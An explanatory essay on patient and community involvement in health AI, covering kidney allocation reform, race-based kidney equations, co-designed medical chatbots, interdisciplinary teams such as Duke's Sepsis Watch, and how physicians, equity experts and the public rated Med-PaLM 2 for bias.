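The 7.7% figure is imprecise because it represents one study out of 13, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 36%. The result of zero out of 45 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. That upper limit assumes the papers were a random sample, but they were the newest ones in the database.

That one lung study may not have involved anyone, because authors can meet the checklist's reporting requirement by either describing the involvement or stating that there was none. The 45 cancer studies didn't report either way.

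Involvement also matters more for some tools than for others. Patients could say a lot about what a flare-up feels like two days before it sends them to hospital. They probably have less to say about software that copies the size of a tumour from a report into a database, though they may have views on who sees the results.

### Not reported and not done

Smiley and colleagues found no reports of patient and public involvement in developing the studies. They called this a "complete absence", but they had recorded "no" and "not reported" as a single answer, so their data can't show that none took place.

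The relationship is simple:

share of papers that report involvement = share of teams that involved people × share of those teams that mention it

Suppose 3% of papers report involvement. The true rate is 3% if every team that involves patients writes about it, but 12% if only one in four does. Reviewers could find out which is closer by emailing the teams.

The *BMJ* and its sister journals also require a section on involvement, and about 40% of these sections report that some took place, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. The figure is lower across journals that don't all have such a rule. *Patient Bridge Role* cites an analysis of 3,000 health research papers from 2020, of which about 21% reported involvement. The requirement may explain part of the gap, but the *BMJ* journals may also attract researchers who involve patients more often.

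Across the three AI reviews, at most two of 67 studies (3%) reported community involvement. The samples are small and cover only three topics, but 3% is far enough below the 21% for health research in general to suggest that health AI lags behind, at least in reporting.

### Ten years of argument over kidneys

Counting papers doesn't show whether involvement changes anything. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (Russell Sage Foundation) gives one of the fullest accounts of the public influencing a medical algorithm, the one used to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. The algorithm is a published formula, not a model that learns from data, so the case is only indirect evidence about health AI. But its designers, like the clinic network, had to decide how to rank patients when there isn't enough help for everyone.

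The old rules often wasted years of a kidney's useful life. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, explains that a young donor's kidney could go to an older patient with few years to live, while a young patient might get an elderly donor's kidney and later need another transplant. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the national system, began reviewing the rules in 2003 with public hearings, according to the timeline in UNOS (2013).

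The first big idea was "life years from transplant", or LYFT. A formula would estimate how many extra years of life a transplant would give each patient, and patients with more to gain would move up the list. In February 2007, hundreds of people spent a day in Dallas discussing it. Robinson told Tech Policy Press that they included surgeons, nurses, social workers and data scientists, as well as people who had received or donated a kidney. UNOS (2008) then asked patients, donors' families and the public to comment on a version that added an "element of justice" by also giving credit for time spent on dialysis.

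The difficulty was age, since younger people usually have more years to gain. UNOS (2012) published estimates for five versions of the rule.

| Version | Estimated gain in life years | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
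| Longevity matching | 8,380 | 52% |

At a second public forum in 2009, which patient organisations attended, participants worried that the system was becoming too complicated. They recommended age matching as a simpler approach. UNOS then drafted a plan in which 80% of kidneys would go first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The other 20% would follow longevity matching, in which the kidneys likely to last longest go to the patients likely to live longest.

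UNOS (2011) invited comments on this plan from 15 February to 1 April. UNOS's *Kidney Committee Update* records general support for longevity matching for some kidneys, but also concerns about age matching, which the committee dropped that year. The objection to age matching had legal as well as moral weight because US law restricts age discrimination in federally funded programmes.

The 2012 proposal kept longevity matching for the best 20% of kidneys and the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival. Of the 225 responses to it, 121 (54%) were in favour, according to OPTN/UNOS's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013). The new rule took effect on 4 December 2014, more than a decade after the review began (Data & Society, *Databite No. 140*). The rule also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped patients whose doctors had been slow to put them on the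 list.

The longevity matching version gains about 17,400 fewer estimated life years than the LYFT version in the table, a loss of two thirds of the gain, but it raises the share of kidneys going to people over 50 from 29% to 52%. That is still a smaller share than older patients had been receiving. OPTN/UNOS's *Kidney Proposal FAQ* said the 2012 proposal wouldn't deny them a transplant, but it also said that people aged 50 and over were then receiving more than 60% of deceased donors' kidneys.

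Whether this was a good trade depends on the weight given to total years of life versus an equal chance of treatment, so there was good reason to ask the public. It is harder to say how much patients influenced the outcome, because surgeons and other professionals also took part, and the legal risk might have ended age matching even if no patient had complained. Participants also disagreed, since age matching came from one public forum and was dropped after the next consultation. Still, the process is documented from the proposal through the objections to the changed rule, which is true of very few health AI projects.

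### The race term

The long debate over kidney allocation did not fix another problem. For patients not yet on dialysis, waiting time usually begins when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below (a healthy young adult scores around 100). Hospitals calculate the estimate from a blood test, age and sex. Until recently, the common equations also included race, which gave Black patients a higher result.

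A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159. Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have identical blood tests, and the equation gives 18 before any adjustment for race. The patient who isn't Black starts building up waiting time. The Black patient's estimate becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so that patient can't start building up waiting time until the disease gets worse.

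In 2021, a task force from two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation that did not include race, after hearing from patients as well as clinicians and researchers. The transplant network banned race-based estimates for listing patients in 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old equations had delayed and to give them credit for the lost time. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had received credit for an average of two years of waiting time.

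This was a large correction, though credit for extra waiting time does not guarantee a transplant. Because kidneys are scarce, some other patients now wait longer. Like the allocation rule, the kidney-function equation is a fixed formula. The case is also weak evidence for community involvement in particular, because doctors, researchers and medical students had pressed for the change too.

It does suggest a limit to public consultation. People who comment on a ranking rule may never look at the numbers that go into it, especially if someone else calculates them. In the clinic network, a panel could spend months discussing who should get phone calls without learning that the free clinic's records are missing.

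### The nearest thing to a comparison in health AI

No health AI study appears to have built the same system with and without community involvement and compared the two. Two Chinese studies of medical chatbots come closest. Overlapping teams published them on the same day in January 2026.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues developed PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes the doctor a report (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026). The people who helped refine it included 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 physicians. They tried to provoke harmful or biased answers, and the developers adjusted the chatbot in response.

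PreA, a co-designed chatbot, was tested in a randomised trial with 2,069 participants at two hospitals. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for people who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Patients who used it also found it easier to communicate with their doctor. The trial shows that PreA was useful, but it can't show whether co-design contributed to this, because the control group had no chatbot.

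The researchers also ran an earlier experiment with 300 simulated patients, comparing PreA with a version they had trained further on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. Experts scored each report out of 5 without knowing which version had written it.

| Part of the report | Co-designed PreA | Co-designed PreA with extra training on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 4.56 | 3.86 |
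| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The version with extra training gave no diagnosis in 30% of the cases that needed one. It had learned the habits of rushed doctors, including their unfriendly tone.

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, training on poor examples made a good chatbot worse. This doesn't support their conclusion that co-design works better than passively collecting local data, because both versions of the chatbot were co-designed. To measure the effect of co-design, they would have needed a version that developers had refined for just as long without any patients, nurses or health workers.

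*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work with 36 patients, carers and community health workers in Beijing on a chatbot called P&P Care. Of 32 community participants who had felt anxious about using such a tool, 26 felt less anxious after changes to the chatbot. The participants appear to have included people who helped to design it, and they may have judged their own work generously.

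The rural pilot is more convincing. In the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four of ten patients could finish a consultation because the connection was poor. Engineers added offline functions and reduced the data the chatbot needed, and in later technical tests 98.43% of consultations finished. In the main trial, 31 of 2,202 people (1.4%) dropped out because of network problems. However, ten patients is a very small sample, and most trial participants didn't live in those mountains. A field test without any co-design would probably have exposed the same fault, much as Google's visits to Thai clinics did.

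The team tested one suggestion from participants in a randomised trial. Older people in the workshops didn't know how to start a conversation with a chatbot, so the team made video lessons of 30 seconds or less. Among the 2,113 people in the trial, those who received the lessons scored 2.95 out of 5 for awareness of their own health needs, compared with 2.34 for those who used the chatbot without them, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The gain was smaller in rural areas (0.53 points) than in towns and cities (0.73), which is disappointing because the tool is meant for places with few doctors.

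Both groups used the co-designed chatbot, so this trial can't measure the effect of co-design as a whole, and a developer might have thought of the lessons anyway. But the trial links a need that people described to a change in the system and then to a measured result, and other teams could copy this approach.

Most of the remaining evidence is the opinion of people who run involvement projects. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) describes a panel of 14 patients who meet monthly to discuss AI tools. After a year, the organisers report that patients give useful advice without slowing the assessments. The organisers are well placed to judge delays, but less so the value of a panel they run themselves.

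The lack of comparisons also has a practical reason. *The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health* cites Donia and Shaw's argument that machine learning systems change over time, which makes it hard to trace the effect of what users said.

The clinic network could avoid this problem by saving a copy of its model before the panel's first meeting. A year later, it could run the old and new versions on the same patients and compare which patients each version identifies. Ideally, a second group of developers would spend that year improving the old version without the panel, because a year of extra work might improve the model even without the panel's input.

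Even then, ten walk-in patients in need would be too few to compare the models. Suppose the old model finds three of them, and the new one finds the same three plus three more. If the two models were equally good, all three differences would favor the same model a quarter of the time by chance (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25). The network would have to combine several years of patients or work with other clinics.

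### Evidence from trials and public health

Researchers have measured the effects of involvement more carefully outside AI. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention in clinical trials* (Crocker et al., 2018) combined 19 studies on recruitment. Involvement raised the odds that someone would join a trial by 16% (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 30 out of 100 people would otherwise have joined, about 33 would join with involvement. There were too few studies to tell whether involvement also kept people in the trial.

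The effect seemed larger when the people involved had lived experience of the condition (odds ratio 3.14, compared with 1.07 when they didn't), but this comparison was exploratory, so the result is tentative. Some projects also made other changes at the same time, which may account for part of the overall benefit.

In public health, O'Mara-Eves, Brunton, Oliver and colleagues (2015) pooled 131 studies for *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups*. Engagement programmes improved health behaviours by 0.33 standard deviations and health itself by 0.16. An effect of 0.16 means that a random person from an engagement programme would be healthier than one from the comparison group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the programmes had no effect.

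Many engagement programmes deliver a service as well as giving people a say, so these averages can't separate the effects of the two. In *Community engagement and empowerment to address health inequalities*, MacDonald, Martin and colleagues found four reviews of co-designed services. All had encouraging results, but none conclusively showed that co-design added anything to the services themselves. Only one study in those reviews tested this directly. It compared a programme that the community helped to lead with training health workers without community engagement, both aimed at improving depression care for African American people. The community programme did more to improve quality of life and physical activity, and to reduce hospital stays and risk factors for homelessness.

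The best evidence in the review is for community health workers, local people who help their neighbours to use health care. Across 41 studies, their programmes lowered systolic blood pressure by 3.7 mmHg in disadvantaged people with hypertension. In another review, of 76 studies, they raised cancer screening by 10 to 13 percentage points. However, the workers achieve this by visiting people, teaching them and booking appointments, which a patient who comments on a model's target six times a year does not do.

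MacDonald and colleagues also prioritised reviews with strong numerical results when choosing what to include, so their summary may be too favourable. Most of the research came from the US. Some effects faded quickly. In programmes based mainly in churches, for example, the fall in systolic blood pressure shrank from 3.0 mmHg at three months to 0.7 mmHg at a year. According to one review, helping patients through cancer care could even widen inequalities if the help didn't reach those who were worst off.

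These results are most relevant to the parts of a health AI project that depend on people's choices. Answering a call from an unknown nurse is a bit like joining a trial or going for screening, so patients who helped to plan the calls might well get more of their neighbours to answer. The results provide little evidence about whether a panel would get the free clinic's records into the model.

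## Working across computing, medicine and social science

Suppose the clinic network has chosen its five team members well, hiring a nurse from the free clinic, a doctor, a social scientist and two data scientists before anyone chose a target. The nurse knows that walk-in patients' records never reach the network. The model could still be deployed without those records if her colleagues misunderstand her, or if she is consulted only after the data budget is spent.

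Researchers have learned about such failures mainly by interviewing teams and watching them work. These methods are good at showing how a failure happens, but not how common it is. The studies also don't compare projects that tried a remedy with projects that didn't, so the main evidence for most advice on working together is what people who followed it say about it.

### One word, several meanings

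For *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (2023), Aquino, Carter and colleagues interviewed 72 people who work with health AI, including 22 clinicians, 17 regulators and ten developers. Most saw bias as a problem. A few denied that it arises in medicine, or in Australia, where the researchers are based. One clinician argued that a rib fracture is the same whatever the patient's colour or nationality.

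Some of this disagreement is about facts, but some comes from the word "bias". Statisticians use it to mean a systematic error in an estimate, while social scientists are more likely to mean prejudice or unfair treatment. The clinician may be right that broken ribs look alike, but bias could still affect who gets sent for a scan or how doctors interpret it. The standard grade for knee arthritis, which is also based on X-rays, missed much of Black patients' pain.

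The interviewees also disagreed about who should act. Some developers accepted that AI needs more representative data, but thought people outside science and technology should obtain it. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias in Health Care*, a survey of 151 specialists in health AI, 31% rated their own projects as fair and 34% as moderately fair, though respondents who gave the same rating may have understood fairness differently.

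*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes similar trouble with the terms "validation" and "ground truth" in a US radiology department. To AI developers, validating a model meant comparing its answers with the labels on a reserved set of images. They called those labels the ground truth, though many were only radiologists' opinions. Radiologists prefer to confirm an opinion about a breast lump with a biopsy or long-term follow-up.

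The clinic network's team could write a short glossary, with a plainer wording for each term that people use differently.

| Word | Usual meaning in machine learning | Another meaning on the team | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Systematic error in the model's estimates | Prejudice or unfair treatment | "The model misses seven of the ten walk-in patients in need" |
| Validation | A test on data kept out of training | Confirming a diagnosis with stronger evidence | "We tested the model on last year's records from the same clinics" |
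| Ground truth | The labels that the model should match | What is really wrong with the patient | "Emergency admissions in the network's own records" |

The closest documented example is Sepsis Watch, a tool that a team at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina built to warn emergency staff about patients who may have sepsis. Doctors have no single agreed definition of sepsis, and experts who review the same cases often disagree. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) explains that clinicians on the team specified and reviewed every piece of data in the model. They also helped design a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, which states what the model predicts and where staff shouldn't use it, such as in intensive care. The team believes this openness built trust, but it was judging its own work.

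### Benchmark scores and experience

People who agree on every definition can still disagree about what counts as evidence. Lebovitz and colleagues followed 23 managers in a hospital's radiology department for 11 months of 2019, through 31 meetings and 22 interviews. Most of the managers also worked as radiologists, and they were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. All five tools had impressive published scores but disappointed the managers in the hospital's own pilot studies.

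Most of the scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Tool | Published score | Where the labels came from | Result of the hospital's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 (a measure similar to AUC) | Four experts, checked by a neuroradiologist | Explore further |
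| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Three children's radiologists | Explore further |
| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Explore further |
| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Unclear |
| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies or a year's follow-up | Unclear |

The managers had the most doubts about the two tools with the best labels because they considered more than the scores. One manager thought the existing method of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. Some false alarms were acceptable from the chest tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the images. The ultrasound tool, however, took extra time because radiologists had to draw boxes around each lump.

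A model's score against experts' labels can also mislead. If a radiologist mislabels ten of 100 scans, a model that gets every scan right will score 90%, while a model that matches all the radiologist's labels, including the mistakes, will score 100%. This is a realistic worry, since research that Lebovitz and colleagues cite puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases. Their own study covers one hospital, and imaging models have improved a lot since 2019, but someone still has to decide which answers are right before a model can be scored.

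Developers elsewhere have noticed the same gap. Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 researchers and innovators in 13 countries, from Argentina to Indonesia, for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. One interviewee spoke of a system that was 99% accurate but had little practical use.

Interviews and observation can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure, although 20 or 30 interviews can't show how many patients have it. At Duke, an anthropologist studied Sepsis Watch through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The designers had planned for the software to flag a patient, a nurse to phone the emergency doctor, and the doctor to decide what to do. In practice, nurses were reading the patient's full record before each call so they could answer the doctor's questions. Only about one in five patients with a high risk score had sepsis,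 so a nurse who just read out the alert would usually have been passing on a false alarm.

The clinic network could send a data scientist and the social scientist to the free clinic together for a few days. The data scientist would see how staff create the records and could ask right away whether a gap staff mention would show up in the data. The Duke observations and Google's visits to Thai clinics support observing clinics in person, but they don't show that a joint visit works better than sending one observer who reports back.

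### Experts as suppliers of labels

Many developers talk to experts only to get data from them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed 68 developers for *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), all building AI for places with few resources, in health and other fields. The developers treated experts such as radiologists and farmers as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data were poor, they tended to blame the field workers, whom they saw as lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions. The interviews are good evidence of the developers' attitudes, but not of how well the experts worked.

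Published papers show a similar pattern. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024) reviewed 112 papers on machine learning systems that mentioned experts or expertise. Many never defined what an expert was, and few drew on knowledge from outside formal education and professional qualifications. They mostly used experts for textbook knowledge, for instance by having them label data. A team that worked this way might ask the free clinic's nurse to mark which patients have diabetes without asking her why those patients miss appointments.

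Treating experts as labellers can also make the labels less reliable. For the mammogram tool, Lebovitz and colleagues found that developers had told radiologists not to look at patients' earlier images, so that the radiologists and the AI would judge the same material. Radiologists regard ignoring earlier images as malpractice, so the labels recorded decisions made under conditions they would not accept at work.

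Duke's clinicians had a much bigger role. Front-line doctors proposed the project in 2016 and told the developers that most of the harm to patients came from poor follow-up after staff had spotted sepsis. The team therefore designed much of Sepsis Watch to track whether patients were getting each step of their treatment. If the team had only asked these doctors to label cases, it would probably have improved detection without addressing poor follow-up.

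Teams can also lose useful information when they combine experts' answers. For its test of the bone-age tool, the hospital averaged two senior radiologists' estimates. If one says 10 years and the other says 12, the average is 11, which neither radiologist estimated. It would be better to keep both answers and find out why they differ.

A written log of disagreements does this for larger decisions. Each entry could record the question, each person's position and reasons, who decided, and what evidence would reopen it. In the clinic network, an entry might record that the nurse wanted to delay training until the free clinic's records arrived, and that the managers refused because the request would take four months. It might also record that they agreed to reconsider if the model missed more than half of the walk-in patients in need.

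Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk describe a related framework in which developers and the people affected keep renegotiating what fairness requires and explain the compromises to users. The case for a log is mostly common sense. It will make it harder for the managers to claim later that nobody warned them, though it won't give the nurse more power.

### Different timetables

Sepsis Watch took two and a half years to reach patients, and building the technology took less than half of that time. The team spent the first year defining the problem, preparing the data and starting to design the workflow. It spent the second year building and testing the model and its software, and the last six months connecting everything to the hospital's records and routines.

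Such a year may frustrate a data scientist who hopes to start training models in the first month, but the Duke team had good reason to be patient. An earlier warning system at the hospital had fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its alerts.

Regulators may move even more slowly. One of the people Baka and colleagues interviewed spent six or seven months getting a single agency to start talking. Another, from Kenya, said innovators had reached "kilometer ten" when regulators were just starting to run.

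Students face a tighter deadline. *How can we involve Patients?* (Syversen, Umney and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Leeds programme that gives about 50 students four years each to complete a master's degree and a doctorate in medical AI. One student thought patient feedback before data collection would have prevented some of the project's problems. Another phoned patients beforehand but felt too poorly prepared to get much out of the calls.

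The programme tries to bring patients in earlier. A patient representative sits on the board that approves the projects students can choose from. Students also learn to write in plain English, present their projects to a panel of patients, and attend workshops where patients suggest problems for AI to solve. Several students found these activities motivating and became more confident talking to patients. Others, particularly those developing new methods for researchers, worried that compulsory involvement would waste patients' time. One was building a tool for pathologists, who rarely meet patients, and found it hard to see how to involve patients.

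This evidence consists of the student authors' own reflections, which they collected informally. Students who chose to write about patient involvement may also have liked it more than their classmates did. The paper doesn't show that the programme led to better models.

To improve coordination, Duke's hospital created a full-time post for someone to work with front-line staff, help with training and link departments. This person can tell the data scientists when nurses are about to change their shifts, or warn the nurses that a decision about data is two weeks away. The Duke team presents the post as part of what made the tool work, but there is no comparison with a hospital without one. The clinic network's panel coordinator, who works one day a week, would not have time to do this as well.

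### Whose work gets the credit

Nurses did a lot of the translating at Duke, although it wasn't their official job. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how Sepsis Watch disrupted working relationships that the nurses then had to repair. For example, a nurse had to phone a doctor about the doctor's own patient, which required some tact. In the Data & Society talk *Disruption and Repair*, a nurse practitioner and a programme manager from Duke discuss how nurses used their knowledge of colleagues' schedules to make the system work.

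Elish and Watkins call this work hidden and undervalued. Career incentives can also get in the way of a joint project. A computer scientist may get a publication from a slightly more accurate model, but probably won't get one from a month spent fixing how nurses receive alerts. A sociologist may get a publication from the project, but other sociologists may not count a technical paper with 12 authors as much of an achievement.

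Sendak and colleagues reduced this conflict by putting their definition of sepsis and their model through peer review in both clinical and technical publications. They said they did this to earn trust, but it also gave doctors and machine learning researchers publications that counted in their own professions. An outside organisation paid for the anthropologist's research, so she didn't depend on the hospital for money.

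The clinic network could agree on authorship at the start, plan a separate paper on the interviews, and pay nurses for the hours they spend on the project. These steps seem fair regardless, but it's unclear whether they would change the model, because the Duke accounts don't link credit or pay to any particular design decision.

### Arriving after the design is fixed

Getting advice late can set a project back even when the developers welcome it. In 2019, another team at Duke began developing a model to detect sepsis in children. According to Tradeoffs (2023), a US health policy podcast, the developers knew about the algorithm that had used cost as a proxy for illness and tried hard to avoid a similar mistake. They spent a month defining sepsis from vital signs and laboratory tests because billing data were often incomplete. After every change, they checked that the model worked equally well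 across races and ethnic groups.

In autumn 2022, when the model seemed nearly finished, Ganga Moorthy showed the team her research. She had found that doctors took much longer to order critical blood tests for Hispanic children who turned out to have sepsis than for white children. She suspected the cause was delays in finding interpreters, or doctors taking Hispanic children's illnesses less seriously.

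Mark Sendak, one of the data scientists, saw at once that this could delay the model's warnings. For example, two children might both develop sepsis at noon. One has a blood test straight away, so the records show sepsis from noon. The other waits two hours for the test, so the records show sepsis from 2 pm. If the model correctly flagged both children at noon, the first flag would count as correct and the second as a false alarm. Training would therefore push the model to wait longer before flagging children like the second one.

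The team's fairness checks could easily have missed this, because they would have compared the model's predictions with the same late labels. Finding the problem took knowledge of how a hospital treats different families. Social scientists study this kind of question, though Moorthy herself is an infectious disease doctor. If she had joined in 2019, the team could have looked for signs of illness that don't depend on a doctor ordering a test.

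International projects can have the same problem on a larger scale. Several people told Baka and colleagues that international partners arrive with goals, datasets and ethical rules already in place. By then, local experts can adjust the details but can't choose a different problem to work on. One interviewee worked in a team of three, with backgrounds in computer science, sociology and social work, that evaluated every system together. Others admitted that their teams knew little about ethics or regulation. The interviewees thought that mixed teams produced fairer systems, but the study didn't measure the fairness of any system.

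*The AI4GH community of practice* (Guedes de Almeida, Rumi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to put local teams in charge. Artificial Intelligence for Global Health (AI4GH) supports projects in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East with money from Canada and the UK. Its projects include chatbots in Quechua in Peru and in Swahili in Kenya. Since 2023 it has also run a network where teams share what they learn. When one working group reported trouble getting governments to adopt AI tools, the network provided workshops and guidance.

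The network's website has 10,046 registered members, but only 98 people appear on its map of potential collaborators. Members and visitors have downloaded its 128 resources 1,056 times, or about eight times each. Guedes de Almeida and colleagues, who belong to the network and worked from its own documents, acknowledge that such figures measure activity and not changes in practice, which they plan to study from the fifth year. The projects are led locally, but the core management team is part of an organisation at the University of Oxford.

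The study by Baka and colleagues isn't independent support for this approach. The same Canadian funder paid for it, the interviewees came mainly from projects with that funder's grants, and one researcher worked on both papers.

### Authority to stop a release

Experts who join a project late, or whom the team has ignored, can still influence a system if they can delay its release. Before launching Sepsis Watch, the Duke team registered a clinical trial, set targets for improvement and talked frankly about switching the system off if it missed them. A safety board that included senior researchers and the chief nursing officer oversaw the trial. A separate committee of hospital leaders met every month and could change how staff used the tool.

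Sendak and colleagues published their account before the trial's results, and they don't describe anyone stopping the system. Their account shows that a hospital can set such rules in advance, but not that the rules would work in a real dispute. According to the paper's description, these bodies also had no patient members. The team relied on ethics review and clinicians to look after patients' interests.

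Without a rule, attention to racial equity depends largely on who is in charge. The researcher Paige Nong interviewed data officials at 13 US academic medical centres and found that only four considered racial equity when they developed or vetted algorithms. Nong told Tradeoffs that this depended on whether a particular leader cared about the issue. The sample was small, and the work had not been peer reviewed at the time.

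The clinic network could let the free clinic's nurse or the social scientist delay a release by up to 30 days with a written objection. The data scientists would have to answer the objection with a test, and the medical director would then decide. The 30-day limit would prevent one person from blocking the project forever, but a stubborn director could also wait out a good objection.

### From an interview to a new cut-off

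An invented case shows how a social scientist's finding could change a model. Suppose the clinic network has joined nine others of the same size, and together they have 10,000 patients and 1,100 places for extra care. The social scientist interviews 30 patients. Eight say they put off seeing a doctor because they owe the clinic money and expect the receptionist to bring it up.

Medical records only cover visits that took place. In MDedge's *Sepsis mortality greater in Black than White children despite similar interventions* (2023), Dr Chomilo points out that hospital alerts similarly rely on information that staff enter after a child arrives, but a family's insurance may affect how soon the parents can bring the child in.

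The data scientists can't tell from eight interviews how common the problem is, so they check the billing records and find 1,200 patients with unpaid bills. These patients see doctors less often than others with the same illnesses. That could mean they are healthier or that they are avoiding care.

To find out, the team picks the 100 patients with unpaid bills who came closest to making the list for extra care, and the 100 without unpaid bills who only just made it. Nurses assess all 200 without knowing their scores or whether they owe money.

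| Group | Patients | In need of extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bill, just missed the list | 100 | 30 |
| No unpaid bill, just made the list | 100 | 10 |

If the two groups swapped places, the programme would gain 30 patients in need and lose ten, reaching 20 more overall with the same number of phone calls. The interviews have led to a result the data scientists can use, and the team can act on it in three ways.

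- It could change the data by adding unfilled prescriptions and the time since each patient's last visit. A Leeds student reports that patients were shocked to learn that some prediction tools leave out the time between visits. But new data won't help much if the target is medical bills, because patients who avoid care also have lower bills.
- It could change the target by asking nurses to assess 1,000 randomly chosen patients and training the model on their judgements. At half an hour per patient, this would take 500 hours of nurses' time.
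- It could change the threshold by lowering the cut-off score for patients with unpaid bills and raising it for everyone else. This is quick, but ten patients in need would lose their places, and some people will object to treating patients differently because of a debt.

The social scientist might prefer to tell receptionists to stop mentioning unpaid bills. That would cost almost nothing and would also help patients who are far from the cut-off. But the records might take a year or more to reflect the change, so the team could lower the cut-off in the meantime. The team should log who agreed to this and when the nurses will repeat their assessment, because the lower cut-off may no longer be justified once patients stop avoiding the clinic.

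## Testing a system with raters of different backgrounds

The clinic network can test its model by counting how many patients in need it finds in each group. Counting is harder for a system that writes text, such as a chatbot the network might use to answer patients' questions about their illnesses and medicines. An answer can be medically accurate and still insult the patient or assume that they own a car. Developers therefore use raters, people who judge a system's outputs during testing, and must choose who those raters will be.

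### Three groups of raters

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) compared how physicians, health equity experts and members of the public rated Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model for medical questions. Newer models have since replaced it, but the differences between the raters are still informative. Google funded the study and employed most of the researchers.

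The researchers first worked out what raters should look for. They consulted nine US experts from fields such as law, housing, education and medicine, tried out a draft on five physicians, and studied Med-PaLM 2's own mistakes. They settled on six forms of bias:

- The answer is inaccurate for some groups, for example because it says young people don't get joint disease.
- It leaves out some groups' experiences, such as incontinence in men.
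- It uses stereotypes.
- It ignores causes outside people's control, such as poor access to care, when it explains why a group has worse health.
- It accepts a prejudiced assumption in the question.
- It could lead to some groups getting less help or information than others.

They then assembled seven datasets, with 4,619 examples in total, designed to draw out biased answers.

| Dataset | Examples | Contents |
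|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 | Requests that often contain a prejudiced or false assumption |
| EHAI | 300 | Well-meant questions on topics where US health care is unequal |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 | Questions that people wrote after studying Med-PaLM 2's failures |
| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 | Med-PaLM 2's own variations on questions it had answered badly |
| TRINDS | 106 | Questions about tropical diseases |
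| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Pairs of questions that differ in a detail such as race or place |
| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Similar pairs that Med-PaLM 2 wrote |

Med-PaLM 2 generated about four fifths of the examples, so the total number overstates how much human thought went into them. The raters judged answers to only 661 of the 3,558 questions in the largest set.

Eleven physicians, nine equity experts and 262 consumers gave 17,099 ratings. The equity experts came from fields such as social work and epidemiology, and five of them also had medical training. The consumers came from US survey panels and had no professional training in medicine or health equity. Each consumer rated three answers to questions from a set of 240, of which 140 were ordinary health questions and 100 came from OMAQ.

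The table shows the share of ratings that reported any bias.

| Material | Physicians | Equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set | 7.8% | 22.0% | 42.9% |
| The seven datasets, one answer at a time | 14.1% | 12.6% | – |
| CC-Manual, two answers together | 12.7% | 18.3% | – |

On the mixed set, equity experts reported bias nearly three times as often as physicians, but on the seven datasets, the two groups' rates were close enough that the difference could be chance. One reason is that physicians flagged more answers than equity experts in FBRT-LLM, the largest set. Physicians also flagged more answers to ordinary health searches. Equity experts are therefore not simply stricter than physicians, and a developer who ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about them.

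The groups also differed when they compared two models' answers to the same question. For ordinary health searches, equity experts judged Med-PaLM 2 less biased than its predecessor 19.3% of the time and more biased 2.0% of the time. Physicians saw a difference in only about 4% of cases. If the developers had asked only physicians, they would have seen little sign of the improvement that equity experts noticed.

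With so few experts, some of these differences may come from individual raters. One physician rated 3,006 items and another rated 96, so a few people who rated many items could have raised or lowered the whole group's rate. The researchers also had no information about the experts' ethnicity or gender, so they could compare physicians with equity experts but couldn't tell whether the experts' own backgrounds affected their ratings.

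### Age, race and gender among the public

The consumers did report their demographics.

| Consumers | Share of ratings that reported bias |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 68.3% |
| Aged 65 and over | 21.7% |
| Black | 58.6% |
| White | 37.1% |
| Men | 44.3% |
| Women | 41.3% |

Age made the biggest difference, with the widest gaps for stereotypes, missing experiences and missing explanations of inequality. After adjusting for age and gender, the odds that a Black rater reported bias were about 1.8 times those of a White rater (95% confidence interval roughly 1.1 to 3). The interval should probably be wider, because the analysis seems to treat each person's three ratings as coming from three different people. The gap between men and women was not statistically significant.

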